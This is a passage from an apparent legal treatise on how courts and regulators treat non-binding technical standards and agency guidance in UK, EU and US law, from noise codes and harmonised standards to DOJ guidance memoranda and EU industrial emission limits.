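The trial judge rejected her claim. The Court of Appeal allowed it under the Factories Act, with liability from January 1978, because a 1976 British Standard gave employers a way to estimate how many workers would lose hearing at levels below 90 decibels. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two.

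Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, began from a 1968 case under which an employer may follow a recognised practice unless it is "clearly bad" or the employer knows more about the risk than most. He found strong evidence that 90 decibels was the recognised limit. An independent engineer testified that it had been his profession's standard advice until the late 1980s, and the British Standard referred readers to the code for a limit. The Standard's tables offered no obvious alternative, so a court that rejected 90 would have had to choose its own figure. For sixty-year-olds exposed for forty years, the added risk of a given hearing loss was about 6% at 86 decibels, 5% at 85 and 4% at 84.

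On the statutory claim, Lord Mance held that safety must be judged by the knowledge and standards of the time. He also described the Court of Appeal's demand for a "substantial disproportion" between cost and risk as an unjustified gloss on the words "reasonably practicable". That remark was not necessary to the decision, and HSE still uses the *Edwards* test, but a defendant could cite it in argument.

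Employers who knew more lost the code's protection earlier. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, an average employer could rely on the code until the terms of a European directive became generally known in 1988, and then had two years to act. Pretty Polly and a Courtaulds subsidiary were potentially liable from the start of 1985, because they had understood the risk by the beginning of 1983. In a December 1982 memorandum, Pretty Polly had told managers that nobody should work above 80 decibels if the company wanted no risk of hearing damage. Lord Mance, who was outvoted on this point, thought the earlier date unfair because the two companies had no special information. In his view, the trial judge was blaming them "for ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough".

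Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. Lord Kerr argued that an employer who relies on the code must be taken to have read its warning, which meant that some workers would lose hearing at noise levels below 90 decibels. The code did not estimate how many workers would be affected or how badly. He thought a prudent employer should have made that estimate once the means to do so became available in 1976, and that the law should not deny protection to vulnerable workers because they are a minority. The code's publisher had called it a "blueprint for action", and Lord Kerr rejected treating it as a blueprint for inaction. Both dissenters considered ear protection affordable.

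Lord Kerr's reading of the code is hard to answer. The majority had a better point about how officials applied it. When a factory inspector measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly in 1975, he recommended no action. It would be harsh to hold an employer negligent for failing to be stricter than the inspectorate, although Mrs Baker bore the consequences. A government committee had foreseen this problem in 1963, when it advised against early noise legislation partly because minimum standards would suggest that nobody needed to do more than comply, even where lower noise levels were dangerous.

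### The American general duty clause

The US Congress had taken a different approach in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. For the first two years, the Act let OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, incorporate existing national consensus standards as binding rules without the usual rulemaking procedure. For dangers that no specific rule covers, the Act's general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

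To enforce the clause, OSHA must prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it. Non-binding documents are most useful for proving recognition and feasibility. An ANSI standard, a manufacturer's warning or a trade association's safety guide can show that an industry knew about a danger and had a way to deal with it. Unlike section 17, the clause attaches no presumption to these documents, and OSHA keeps the burden of proof throughout.

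An employer's own records can serve the same purpose. In February 2010 a killer whale, Tilikum, dragged a trainer, Dawn Brancheau, into the water at SeaWorld in Orlando and killed her. OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the citation in *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014). The court relied less on trade guidance than on SeaWorld's incident reports about its whales, its special precautions for Tilikum and its managers' acknowledgment of the danger. It also accepted that barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales were feasible, partly because SeaWorld had already adopted such measures with Tilikum after the death.

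*SeaWorld* and *Baker* both give companies an incentive not to investigate and document risks, because doing so may make them liable sooner. Under the American clause, an industry standard reduces this incentive, because OSHA can use it to prove that the industry recognized the hazard even if the employer has no records.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the US Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the government should not use the clause against dangers that are part of a performance or sport, and compared close contact with whales to tackling in football. In July 2025 OSHA proposed a rule along similar lines. The clause would no longer require employers to remove a hazard that is integral to a professional or performance-based activity if removing it would fundamentally change the activity. Employers would still have to make good-faith efforts to control the hazard in other ways. The proposal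 targets performers, athletes and similar occupations, and would leave the role of industry standards in ordinary factories and warehouses largely unchanged.

### How a European standard earns a presumption

European product law gives firms a legal benefit for following technical standards. Before 1985, European legislators tried to agree detailed technical rules for each type of product, which was slow. Under the New Approach, adopted that year and revised in 2008, legislation states only the "essential requirements", such as that a machine must not expose its operator to certain dangers. Standards bodies supply the technical detail in voluntary harmonised standards. If a manufacturer applies one, authorities presume that its product meets the essential requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

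A standard acquires this effect in several stages, most of them now governed by Regulation 1025/2012:

1. The European Commission sends a formal request to one or more of the European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, describing what the standard must cover and by when.
2. If the body accepts, a technical committee drafts the standard. National standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on the text.
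3. The Commission checks whether the result satisfies its request and the legislation.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal* of the EU. The presumption depends on this publication, so a finished standard without it has no special effect.
5. A member state or the European Parliament may object that a standard is inadequate, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

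The EU's AI Act uses the same mechanism for high-risk AI systems. It is well established for machinery, where *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) reports that a list published in 2016 had 529 entries. Some of these standards set out general design principles, and others give detailed requirements for one kind of machine, such as industrial trucks. Becker and colleagues consider the detailed ones the most important in practice. They add that engineers often refer to IEC 61508, an international standard on the reliability of electronic safety systems, although it was not a harmonised standard when they wrote. Following it may be good evidence of careful design, but it does not bring the presumption.

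A manufacturer may ignore a harmonised standard and show by other means that its product is safe, but this can be expensive. Under the Machinery Directive, makers of certain dangerous machines, including some saws and presses, may certify their own products only if they have fully applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they must involve an outside assessor. A new regulation replaces the directive in January 2027.

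### Private standards as public law

The Court of Justice of the EU partly answered the question of whether harmonised standards are law in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). Elliott, a builder, had bought crushed rock to put under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors lifted and cracked. Elliott sued the supplier under Irish sales law, and the parties disagreed about what a harmonised standard for such materials meant and how much it mattered.

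The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference in the *Official Journal*, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. It relied on the standard's legal effects and on the Commission's control over the request and the publication. But it held that the presumption from product regulation did not bind an Irish court deciding whether goods sold under a private contract were of merchantable quality. An approved British code is similarly limited, since it has its special force only in a prosecution.

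People have to buy these documents, which is troubling if they are part of the law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel released by coated objects. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that the public interest in people being able to find out what the law expects of them and check whether products comply overrode those commercial interests. The Court did not decide whether copyright can exist in a harmonised standard, so the judgment gave access to documents held by the Commission but did not end the sale of standards.

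The broader objection is that private committees make public choices. Legislators may write that a toy must not endanger a child's health, but a committee decides how much of a chemical is too much and how to measure it. Manufacturers can afford to send engineers to years of meetings more easily than consumer groups can. Justice Donohue raised the same worry in Pennsylvania about the manufacturers who had paid for a ladder standard.

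Defenders of the system reply that the standards are voluntary, that the Commission decides what to request and whether to accept the result, and that national bodies must consult consumers and small firms. Sales of the standards also pay for much of the drafting. The defenders are right about public control, since the Commission can refuse to publish a reference. Their claim that the standards are voluntary is less convincing, because a small manufacturer that cannot afford an outside assessor has little choice but to follow them. Charging for access is the hardest feature to defend. Governments could fund the drafting another way, and a firm hardly has fair notice if it must buy the text to learn what the authorities will compare its product with.

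### A statutory list of benchmarks

Many consumer products have no harmonised standard. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (Regulation 2023/988), which has applied since December 2024, requires businesses to sell only safe products and ranks the documents that help to show what "safe" means. Under article 7, a product that meets a European standard is presumed safe for the risks the standard covers, provided the Commission has published the standard's reference for this purpose. If there is no such standard, a product is presumed safe when it meets the health and safety requirements of the country where it is sold. Authorities may still act against a product presumed safe if they have evidence that it is dangerous.

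Where article 7 does not help, article 8 lists what an assessor must take into account:

- other European standards, international standards and national standards;
- international agreements and voluntary certification schemes;
- the Commission's recommendations and guidelines on assessing product safety;
- the state of the art, including the opinions of recognised scientific bodies;
- codes of good practice in the industry;
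- the safety that consumers may reasonably expect.

It also includes any safety requirements that the Commission has adopted as the basis for a future standard.

Article 8 writes the evidence route into statute. It does not specify how much weight each item deserves or how to resolve conflicts between them, so the assessor keeps much of the discretion that an American jury has. But nobody can object that an industry code is irrelevant because it is voluntary. The Pennsylvania judge who kept ANSI standards from the jury could not have done so under such a provision.

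"State of the art" is a vague term, but German law uses more precise terms, which the Federal Constitutional Court explained in a 1978 order about a planned fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The lowest level, the "generally accepted rules of technology", depends on what most practitioners in a field accept and use, so it can lag behind new methods. The "state of the art" means the forefront of technical development, even if it is not yet generally accepted. The highest level, the "state of science and technology", requires whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. If engineers cannot yet provide them, the authorities may not license the plant.

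A published standard usually fits the lowest level, the accepted rules, best because a committee needs time to agree on it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1998, in a soundproofing case, that the standards of DIN, the national standards body, are private recommendations that may reflect the accepted rules or fall behind them. Following an old standard therefore protects a firm less under a law that demands the state of the art than under one that refers to accepted rules.

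### The new Product Liability Directive

These presumptions mostly concern whether a product may be sold. Compensation for injuries caused by a product falls under a separate law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Liability is strict, but the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

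The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company installs it on a device or supplies it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the cause was an update within its control, or its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

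A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the relevant product safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. If the claimant shows that the product did not comply with a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. This rule resembles the American doctrine of negligence per se, which has a similar condition about the purpose of the safety requirement.

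The word "mandatory" limits the effect on soft law. A harmonised standard is voluntary, so departing from it does not trigger the presumption. The claimant has to show that the product failed the essential requirement behind the standard, and can use the standard as evidence of what that requirement meant. Following a standard is not a defence in itself either. The manufacturer escapes liability on this ground only if a legal requirement caused the defect. This will be rare, because a voluntary standard leaves the manufacturer free to choose a safer design.

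A software company could therefore satisfy a harmonised standard, sell its product lawfully throughout the EU and still have to compensate someone whom the product injures. The noise code gave Mrs Baker's employer a stronger defence, because her claims depended on what a reasonable employer would have done at the time. Under the directive, a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but member states may remove that defence for some products.

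## Legal limits on guidance that acts like law, from 1989

An approved British code or a harmonised European standard affects a case because a legislature decided that it should. Most official guidance has no statute giving it that effect. If an agency punished firms simply for departing from its guidance, it would be making law on its own authority.

Legislatures usually let agencies make binding rules only by a set procedure. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and consider them before adopting the final text ("notice and comment"). This lets people who will have to obey the rule point out its costs and mistakes, and helps elected legislators keep some control over the power they have delegated. The Act exempts from this procedure statements of how an agency plans to use its discretion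 or how it interprets the law, because in theory these do not change anyone's obligations.

A firm may also lack fair notice of a duty that it could find only in an agency's brochures and past settlements. The hotel company Wyndham made this argument against the Federal Trade Commission, without success. Guidance can also be hard to challenge in court, because the agency can argue that its guidance has no legal effect and so leaves nothing to review, even when firms are already spending money to follow it.

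### Recommendations in European courts

Under the EU treaties, recommendations have no binding force. The European Court of Justice's *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989) is the leading decision on what national courts should do with them. Grimaldi, an Italian who had worked in Belgium, sought compensation for a disorder that bends the fingers towards the palm, as an occupational disease. The Belgian fund refused because the disorder was not on the national list. In recommendations of 1962 and 1966, the European Commission had urged member states to adopt a common list and to compensate workers who could prove that an unlisted disease came from their work.

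The Court held that Grimaldi could not claim rights directly under a recommendation. But national courts must consider recommendations, especially where they help interpret national measures that implement them or where they supplement binding European law.

Courts only have a duty to consider recommendations. A judge may read one and still decide that national law supports a different result, so a firm does not lose merely because it ignored a recommendation. But the firm cannot ask the judge to disregard the document as mere advice. *Grimaldi* therefore requires courts to admit recommendations on the evidence route and lets the courts decide how much weight to give them.

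### Banking guidelines and "comply or explain"

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, can put more pressure on firms. Its founding regulation requires supervisors and banks to "make every effort to comply" with its guidelines. Each national supervisor has two months to tell the EBA whether it complies or intends to, and must give reasons if it does not. The EBA then publishes the supervisor's non-compliance. This is known as "comply or explain", but the choice to explain belongs mainly to the supervisor, and a bank has less freedom once its supervisor has adopted the guidelines.

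In March 2016 the EBA issued guidelines on how banks should design and distribute retail products, drawing on lessons from the financial crisis. The French supervisor, the ACPR, published a notice in September 2017 saying that it would comply with the guidelines and applying them to the institutions it regulates. According to the ACPR's *The Court of Justice of the European Union validates the European Banking* (2021), the French Banking Federation challenged the notice in November 2017 before the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. The federation argued that the EBA had exceeded its powers, and the Council of State referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

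In *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that the guidelines were not binding, since a supervisor could decline to follow them if it gave reasons. Nobody could therefore ask the EU courts directly to annul them. A bank or trade body could still dispute their validity in a national court, if national procedure allowed it, and that court could refer the question to the Court of Justice, as the Council of State had done. The Court then examined the EBA's powers and upheld the guidelines. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Michal Bobek, had recommended declaring them invalid, as reported in Agence Europe's *EBA's 2017 guidelines on retail banking products should be declared invalid*.

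Firms are thus protected only indirectly against an agency that exceeds its powers, because they need a national measure to challenge and a national court willing to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The federation later brought another case against EBA guidelines, but Quelhas reports in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* that the Council of State did not refer it.

### American guidance that binds in practice

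American courts can set aside a guidance document if the agency uses it as a regulation. The best-known example is *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), an air pollution case decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Under 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, power stations and factories need operating permits from their state. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 45 days to object to a permit, and the state may not issue it over an objection. Under EPA's 1992 regulation, states had to require "periodic monitoring" of emissions where the emission standard did not already require periodic testing. In September 1998 two EPA officials signed a nineteen-page guidance document under which states were to review most existing standards, including those that already required regular tests, and to add monitoring wherever they found it inadequate.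 Power companies and trade associations sued.

EPA replied that the guidance was not binding, and pointed to a final paragraph saying it was "intended solely as guidance". Judge Raymond Randolph dismissed this as boilerplate that EPA had put at the end of all its guidance since 1991, and wrote that the rest of the document "reads like a ukase", a tsar's decree. In his view, a document binds in practice if the agency treats it like a regulation, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies or state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. EPA conceded that its position on the disputed point was settled. It also did not deny that state officials were citing the guidance to insist on instruments that measured smoke continuously, where the standard called for a trained observer.

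The court then compared the guidance with the regulation and found that EPA had in effect amended the regulation. The companies said that a single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a state that required monthly instead of yearly tests would be imposing a new obligation. EPA had also promised in 1992 to issue new regulations if federal standards turned out to need more monitoring. The court set aside the whole document because the disputed parts were too closely tied to the rest.

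The companies' victory was limited. EPA could still try to impose the same requirements through notice and comment, and agencies may still issue guidance that only explains what a regulation already requires. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court also rejected a line of cases on which Randolph had partly relied. An agency may now change its interpretation of a regulation without inviting comments, as long as the new reading really is an interpretation.

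It is also hard to predict which documents a court will treat as binding. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the D.C. Circuit let EPA keep its guidance on water permits for coal mines, partly because state officials were legally free to ignore it. Then-Judge Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, called the inquiry "quite difficult and confused".

The same doctrine restricts guidance that favours industry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set contaminant levels below which it said it would not take action against food producers. The D.C. Circuit struck down these levels in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) because the FDA had bound itself without hearing from consumers. A federal agency therefore cannot create an absolute safe harbour through guidance alone, although many agencies honour their assurances in practice.

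### Changing instructions to federal enforcers

The executive branch can restrict its own use of guidance more than the courts require, but a later administration can remove the restriction. In November 2017 Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, prohibited the Justice Department from issuing guidance that purported to bind the public. A January 2018 memorandum by Rachel Brand, the associate attorney general, extended the principle to civil enforcement. Department lawyers could no longer treat a failure to follow another agency's guidance as proof that a defendant had broken the law. They could still use evidence that a defendant had read the guidance to show that it knew what the law required.

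President Trump signed two executive orders on agency guidance in October 2019. Order 13891 required agencies to adopt regulations on how they issue guidance and to put it in searchable databases. Thirty-two departments and agencies adopted such regulations, according to *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* (2024), a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that supports these controls. Order 13892 prohibited agencies from treating conduct as a violation solely because it departed from a standard announced only in guidance. President Biden revoked both orders on his first day in office in January 2021. That July his attorney general, Merrick Garland, again allowed Justice Department lawyers to rely on guidance where this was lawful and appropriate, for example as persuasive evidence of what a legal requirement meant.

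Attorney General Pamela Bondi rescinded Garland's memorandum in a one-page document dated 5 February, *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (Department of Justice, 2025). She described guidance as unlawful if an agency issues it without rulemaking but claims that it directly affects private parties' rights and obligations, or uses it as a substitute for rulemaking. She also asked for a report within thirty days on how to eliminate improper uses. Burba and Mathur (2025), in *DOJ's Shifting View of Guidance Documents*, conclude that she revived the substance of the Sessions and Brand memoranda. Her title naturally suggests this, but her text mentions neither memorandum.

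Under a footnote to the memorandum, nobody may rely on the memorandum to create an enforceable right against the government. A company therefore probably could not get a case dismissed merely because a department lawyer had ignored the memorandum. The footnote's wording closely resembles the disclaimer in EPA's guidance, which Randolph had discounted as boilerplate.

The department has continued to both issue and withdraw guidance. In November 2026 it joined the Education Department in withdrawing seven civil rights documents on subjects such as English learners, racial harassment and college admissions, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026). The withdrawals did not change the civil rights statutes.

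On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors assessing compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of AI in the nine-page memorandum. It nonetheless calls for rigorous internal controls to ensure that companies' technology works as planned and that they find and fix problems quickly. The guidance is formally consistent with Bondi's policy because it guides prosecutors' discretion and creates no new offence. But companies have a strong reason to follow it, since prosecutors consider the quality of a compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges and on what terms.

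### How much weight courts give an agency's reading

Until recently, American courts often deferred to agencies on what the law meant. Under a doctrine named after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), they usually accepted an agency's interpretation of its own ambiguous regulation. Under *Chevron* (1984), they accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

The Supreme Court narrowed the first doctrine in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a dispute over a Vietnam veteran's disability benefits. A court must now use all the ordinary methods of interpretation, and may defer to the agency only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its fair and considered judgment. The last condition excludes a new reading that would unfairly surprise regulated firms.

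The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case brought by herring fishing companies that objected to paying for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Burba and Mathur think this decision and Bondi's memorandum together may significantly affect government fraud cases.

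*Loper Bright* probably affects guidance less than regulations, because after 2001 courts seldom applied *Chevron* to informal documents. The Supreme Court also acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that Congress may give an agency discretion, and mentioned "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that leave flexibility. When Congress has authorised an agency to regulate in such terms, judges must still respect the agency's choices within those limits. This helps an agency that writes regulations more than one that relies on guidance.

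### Why firms obey guidance anyway

These doctrines protect only firms that are willing to challenge the guidance. Robert Anthony, a law professor at George Mason University, argued in an influential 1992 article that most firms have little choice but to comply. He thought that agencies often issued guidance with the intent or effect of binding the public, while keeping enough formal discretion to deny this in court. Guidance was truly non-binding, in his view, only if an applicant had a realistic chance of persuading the agency to take a different position. Randolph cited the article in *Appalachian Power*. In *Unlegislated Compulsion* (1998), written for a libertarian think tank, Anthony maintained that law made by agencies is legitimate only if they scrupulously follow the procedures Congress has set.

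Anthony worked mainly from court decisions and documents. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) draws on interviews with 135 people to find out what happens outside court. Parrillo held the interviews between September 2016 and July 2017, and most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. He first asked well-connected contacts at a federal body that studies administrative procedure who had experience with guidance, then asked those people for more names. About a quarter of the interviewees were career agency officials, 48% worked in industry, and 19% worked for non-profit groups or unions. They covered eight fields of regulation, with EPA and the FDA the best represented.

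Parrillo found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but that the pressure depends on how the law regulates them. It is among the strongest for firms that need permission before they can sell a product. A former senior FDA official said that the way to get a drug approved is to find out what the FDA wants and do it without arguing. A company that departs from guidance might spend $100 million on a study before learning that the agency will not accept the study's design.

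A delayed approval can hurt a company as much as a refusal. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until EPA certifies its emissions, and a wait of a year or two could let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill renewing its air permit is in a stronger position, because its old permit stays valid until the new one is ready. Pesticide makers follow EPA's guidance closely while seeking registration, but can refuse many of the agency's requests once their products are registered.

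Frequent inspection puts a different pressure on banks. The rules are so complicated that banks will inevitably break a few, so they want examiners to regard their mistakes as honest. A former official recalled an examiner who criticised a bank by citing an article he himself had written in a Federal Reserve magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank chose not to argue.

Company staff often reinforce this caution. In drug companies, regulatory-affairs specialists, who usually have a background in science or engineering, manage the relationship with the FDA. One industry lawyer said that these specialists regard disagreement with the agency as failure and treat guidance as law. Many large firms in other industries now employ compliance officers whose job is to encourage conduct beyond the legal minimum. Federal sentencing guidelines have encouraged compliance departments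 since 1991, and prosecutors have made such departments a condition of settlements.

A hospital may have to close if the penalty is losing access to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, so its managers can hardly risk a legal argument about whether guidance was binding.

Guidance has less effect where these pressures are weak. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, does not license employers and could inspect each of them only about once a century. A former OSHA official thought that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". A separate safety agency inspects mines four times a year, and mine operators routinely receive and use guidance. OSHA can still use an industry document against an employer under the general duty clause, but few employers will have changed their conduct because they expected this.

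Parrillo agrees with Anthony that the pressure is real but disagrees about its cause. He attributes it to Congress, which requires drugs to be approved and banks to be examined, rather than to the officials who write the guidance. If knowing that firms will comply counted as intending to bind them, many agencies could issue no guidance at all. When officials refuse to make exceptions, it is usually for ordinary reasons: competitors would demand the same treatment, each request takes staff time to assess, and senior managers tend to support their subordinates. Parrillo recommends that agencies publish their reasons for each exception and extend it to similar cases, but acknowledges that this is expensive.

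He does find some officials who refuse exceptions simply because they are convinced their guidance is right. He considers this the most troubling reason, because an agency that sure of its policy should adopt it as a regulation.

The interviews are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how often officials act in bad faith. Parrillo did not draw a random sample, 58 of the 100 interviewees outside government had once worked for an agency, and few officials would admit to evading the law. But people in industry, who had good reason to complain, described much the same structural pressures as the officials did. Parrillo's findings do not refute Anthony's procedural objection, because a firm that must follow guidance to get a licence has lost its right to comment on a binding rule, whatever the official intended.

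Court decisions seem to have little effect on these choices. Only four of the 135 interviewees mentioned judicial deference as a reason to follow guidance, which suggests that *Kisor* and *Loper Bright* will not change daily practice much. Judges look mainly for mandatory words such as "shall", and agencies have learned to avoid them. Parrillo found only one appellate decision that clearly struck down guidance solely because officials applied it rigidly.

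### What this means for the four routes

An agency may still cite guidance as evidence that a risk was known or a precaution feasible. But it has to prove a breach of the statute or regulation itself, so it should not present a departure from the guidance as the violation. In practice, the difference between these two uses of guidance can be small, particularly if the firm settles.

Private plaintiffs face fewer restrictions. The Administrative Procedure Act governs agencies, not private litigants. Trimarco, a tenant injured by a glass door, could use federal safety bulletins against his landlord although they bound nobody. Bondi's memorandum is addressed only to Justice Department employees. The False Claims Act lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf over fraud against federal programmes, and they may cite guidance that department lawyers would avoid, although the department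 can ask a court to dismiss such a suit.

Legislatures can use the presumption and incorporation routes because they have law-making authority that agencies lack. Congress did so in 1970 when it let OSHA turn existing consensus standards into binding rules without the usual procedure. Statutes must still meet constitutional requirements such as fair notice, but Congress does not have to hold notice and comment. An agency acting without such a statute must normally adopt the document's content by regulation, and *Appalachian Power* shows that it cannot avoid this by telling state officials to write new requirements into permits.

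These limits affect the promise route least, because a company that has published its own commitment can hardly complain that it wasn't consulted about the text. It can still argue that the statement was too vague to be a promise, or that the agency has read more into it than a customer would.

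## Pollution permits and "best available techniques", from 1996

The EU's rules on industrial pollution are the clearest example of the incorporation route. To operate, a steelworks or power station needs a permit that sets numerical limits on its emissions. Many of those limits come from technical documents that regulators at first only had to consider. In 2010 the EU made the central part of these documents binding on regulators.

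### From consideration to obligation

Directive 96/61, adopted in 1996, required permits for large industrial installations. National authorities had to base the emission limits on the "best available techniques" (BAT), but the directive did not define these for particular installations such as paper mills or cement kilns. It required the European Commission to organise an exchange of information between governments and industry and to publish the results. A bureau of the Commission's research service in Seville ran the exchange. Officials, industry experts and environmental campaigners worked on reference documents for each sector, describing the available techniques and the emission levels achieved by plants using them. Regulators had to take the relevant document into account, along with the plant's design, location and local conditions, and could then set a limit weaker than the levels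 in the document.

A separate directive of 2001 set maximum emission limits for large coal plants. *Annex VI Emission limit values for NOx (measured as NO2)* (2007) gives the limit for solid-fuel plants above 500 megawatts as 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of flue gas, falling to 200 from 2016. The preamble to the 2001 directive described meeting these limits as "necessary but not sufficient" for compliance with the duty to use best available techniques. But a regulator that copied the maximum into a permit was hard to challenge, because no other figure was binding.

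Practice differed widely between countries, and the Commission blamed this partly on the uncertain status of the Seville documents. In December 2007 it proposed a replacement law, which became the Industrial Emissions Directive (*Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2010). The directive applied to new plants from January 2013 and to most existing ones from January 2014 (Farmer, *Industrial Emissions*, 2012).

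The directive defines each word of "best available techniques". "Techniques" covers the equipment in a plant and how the operator designs, builds, runs and closes it. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if the industry could adopt it under economically and technically viable conditions, even if no plant in the country uses it yet. An industry therefore cannot defend a low standard by pointing to its own custom. Learned Hand made a similar point in the tug case, where he said that a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices.

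Two provisions changed the legal force of the documents. Article 14(3) makes the part of a reference document called the "BAT conclusions" the reference for setting permit conditions. Article 15(3) requires permit limits to ensure that emissions in normal operation do not exceed the levels associated with the best available techniques, which the conclusions usually give as a range. The remaining text, often hundreds of pages on how the techniques work, is still only background. Conclusions from before 2011 also served as the reference for permits, but regulators had no binding range to follow until the Commission had adopted new conclusions under the 2010 procedure.

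The conclusions bind the regulator, who applies them to the operator through the permit. Any argument about which techniques are available happens in Seville, years before an inspector visits the plant. Complying with the range is not always enough, because a regulator may set stricter conditions and must add further measures where local air or water would otherwise fail an environmental quality standard.

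### How a conclusion is made

The conclusions for large combustion plants, published in 2017, went through the following steps:

1. Operators supplied data on the emissions, fuel, equipment and costs of particular plants.
2. A technical working group of national officials, industry representatives and campaigners compared the plants and negotiated a draft. The full text is Lecomte, Ferrería de la Fuente and colleagues' (2017) *Best Available Techniques (BAT) Reference Document for Large Combustion Plants*.
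3. A standing forum with the same three groups gave its opinion on the draft on 20 October 2016. The Commission had to publish this opinion and take it into account.
4. The Commission turned the conclusions into a draft legal decision, and a committee of member states voted on it on 28 April 2017. Approval required a qualified majority, which under the ordinary rules means 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population.
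5. The Commission adopted the decision on 31 July and published it on 17 August 2017.
6. National authorities then had four years to review the permits of the plants concerned, update them where necessary and make sure that the plants complied. The deadline was therefore 17 August 2021.

The fourth step separates this system from ordinary guidance, such as the document that an American court set aside in *Appalachian Power*. The Commission could change permits across the EU because a directive had given it that power and a committee of governments had approved the text. The four-year period also gives operators fair notice.

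### One coal plant's nitrogen oxide limit

A hypothetical power station opened in 1995, burns pulverised hard coal, has a thermal input of 1,000 megawatts and runs for most of the year. Three sets of figures are relevant to it.

The first is the directive's own maximum. Its fifth annex, *Technical provisions relating to combustion plants* (2010), sets this at 200 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre. The authorities check compliance mainly using monthly averages.

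The second is the range in the conclusions, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/1442* (2017). An existing plant of this type has to meet both a yearly average range of 65 to 150 milligrams and a daily range, whose upper end is 200 milligrams for plants that opened before January 2014 and run at least 1,500 hours a year. A new plant would have to achieve a yearly average of 65 to 85 milligrams.

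The third is the permit. Under the 2010 text, the regulator could set a yearly limit of 150 and a daily limit of 200, the weakest figures in each range. It could choose 100 for the year, but not 180 without a special derogation, even though 180 satisfies the annex. It could also set limits over other periods if it checked the monitoring results at least once a year to confirm that emissions had stayed within the ranges. If our plant had been averaging 180, it would have to cut its emissions by a sixth to meet the yearly limit of 150.

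The permit does not tell the operator how to do this. The conclusions list several methods, from adjusting the combustion to passing the flue gas over a catalyst, and describe the list as "neither prescriptive nor exhaustive". They do specify how to measure the result, because an operator could otherwise meet a limit on concentration by adding air. Coal plants must convert their readings to a standard oxygen content of 6%:

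*E*<sub>R</sub> = *E*<sub>M</sub> × (21 − 6) / (21 − *O*<sub>M</sub>)

*E*<sub>M</sub> is the measured concentration, *O*<sub>M</sub> is the measured percentage of oxygen, and *E*<sub>R</sub> is the corrected concentration, which is compared with the limit. If the gas contains 8% oxygen, a reading of 140 milligrams is corrected to 140 × 15/13, or about 162, so the plant exceeds a limit of 150.

A footnote exempts plants that run for less than 1,500 hours a year from the yearly range, so the owner of an old station could avoid the range by running the station only when demand was high.

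### Derogations

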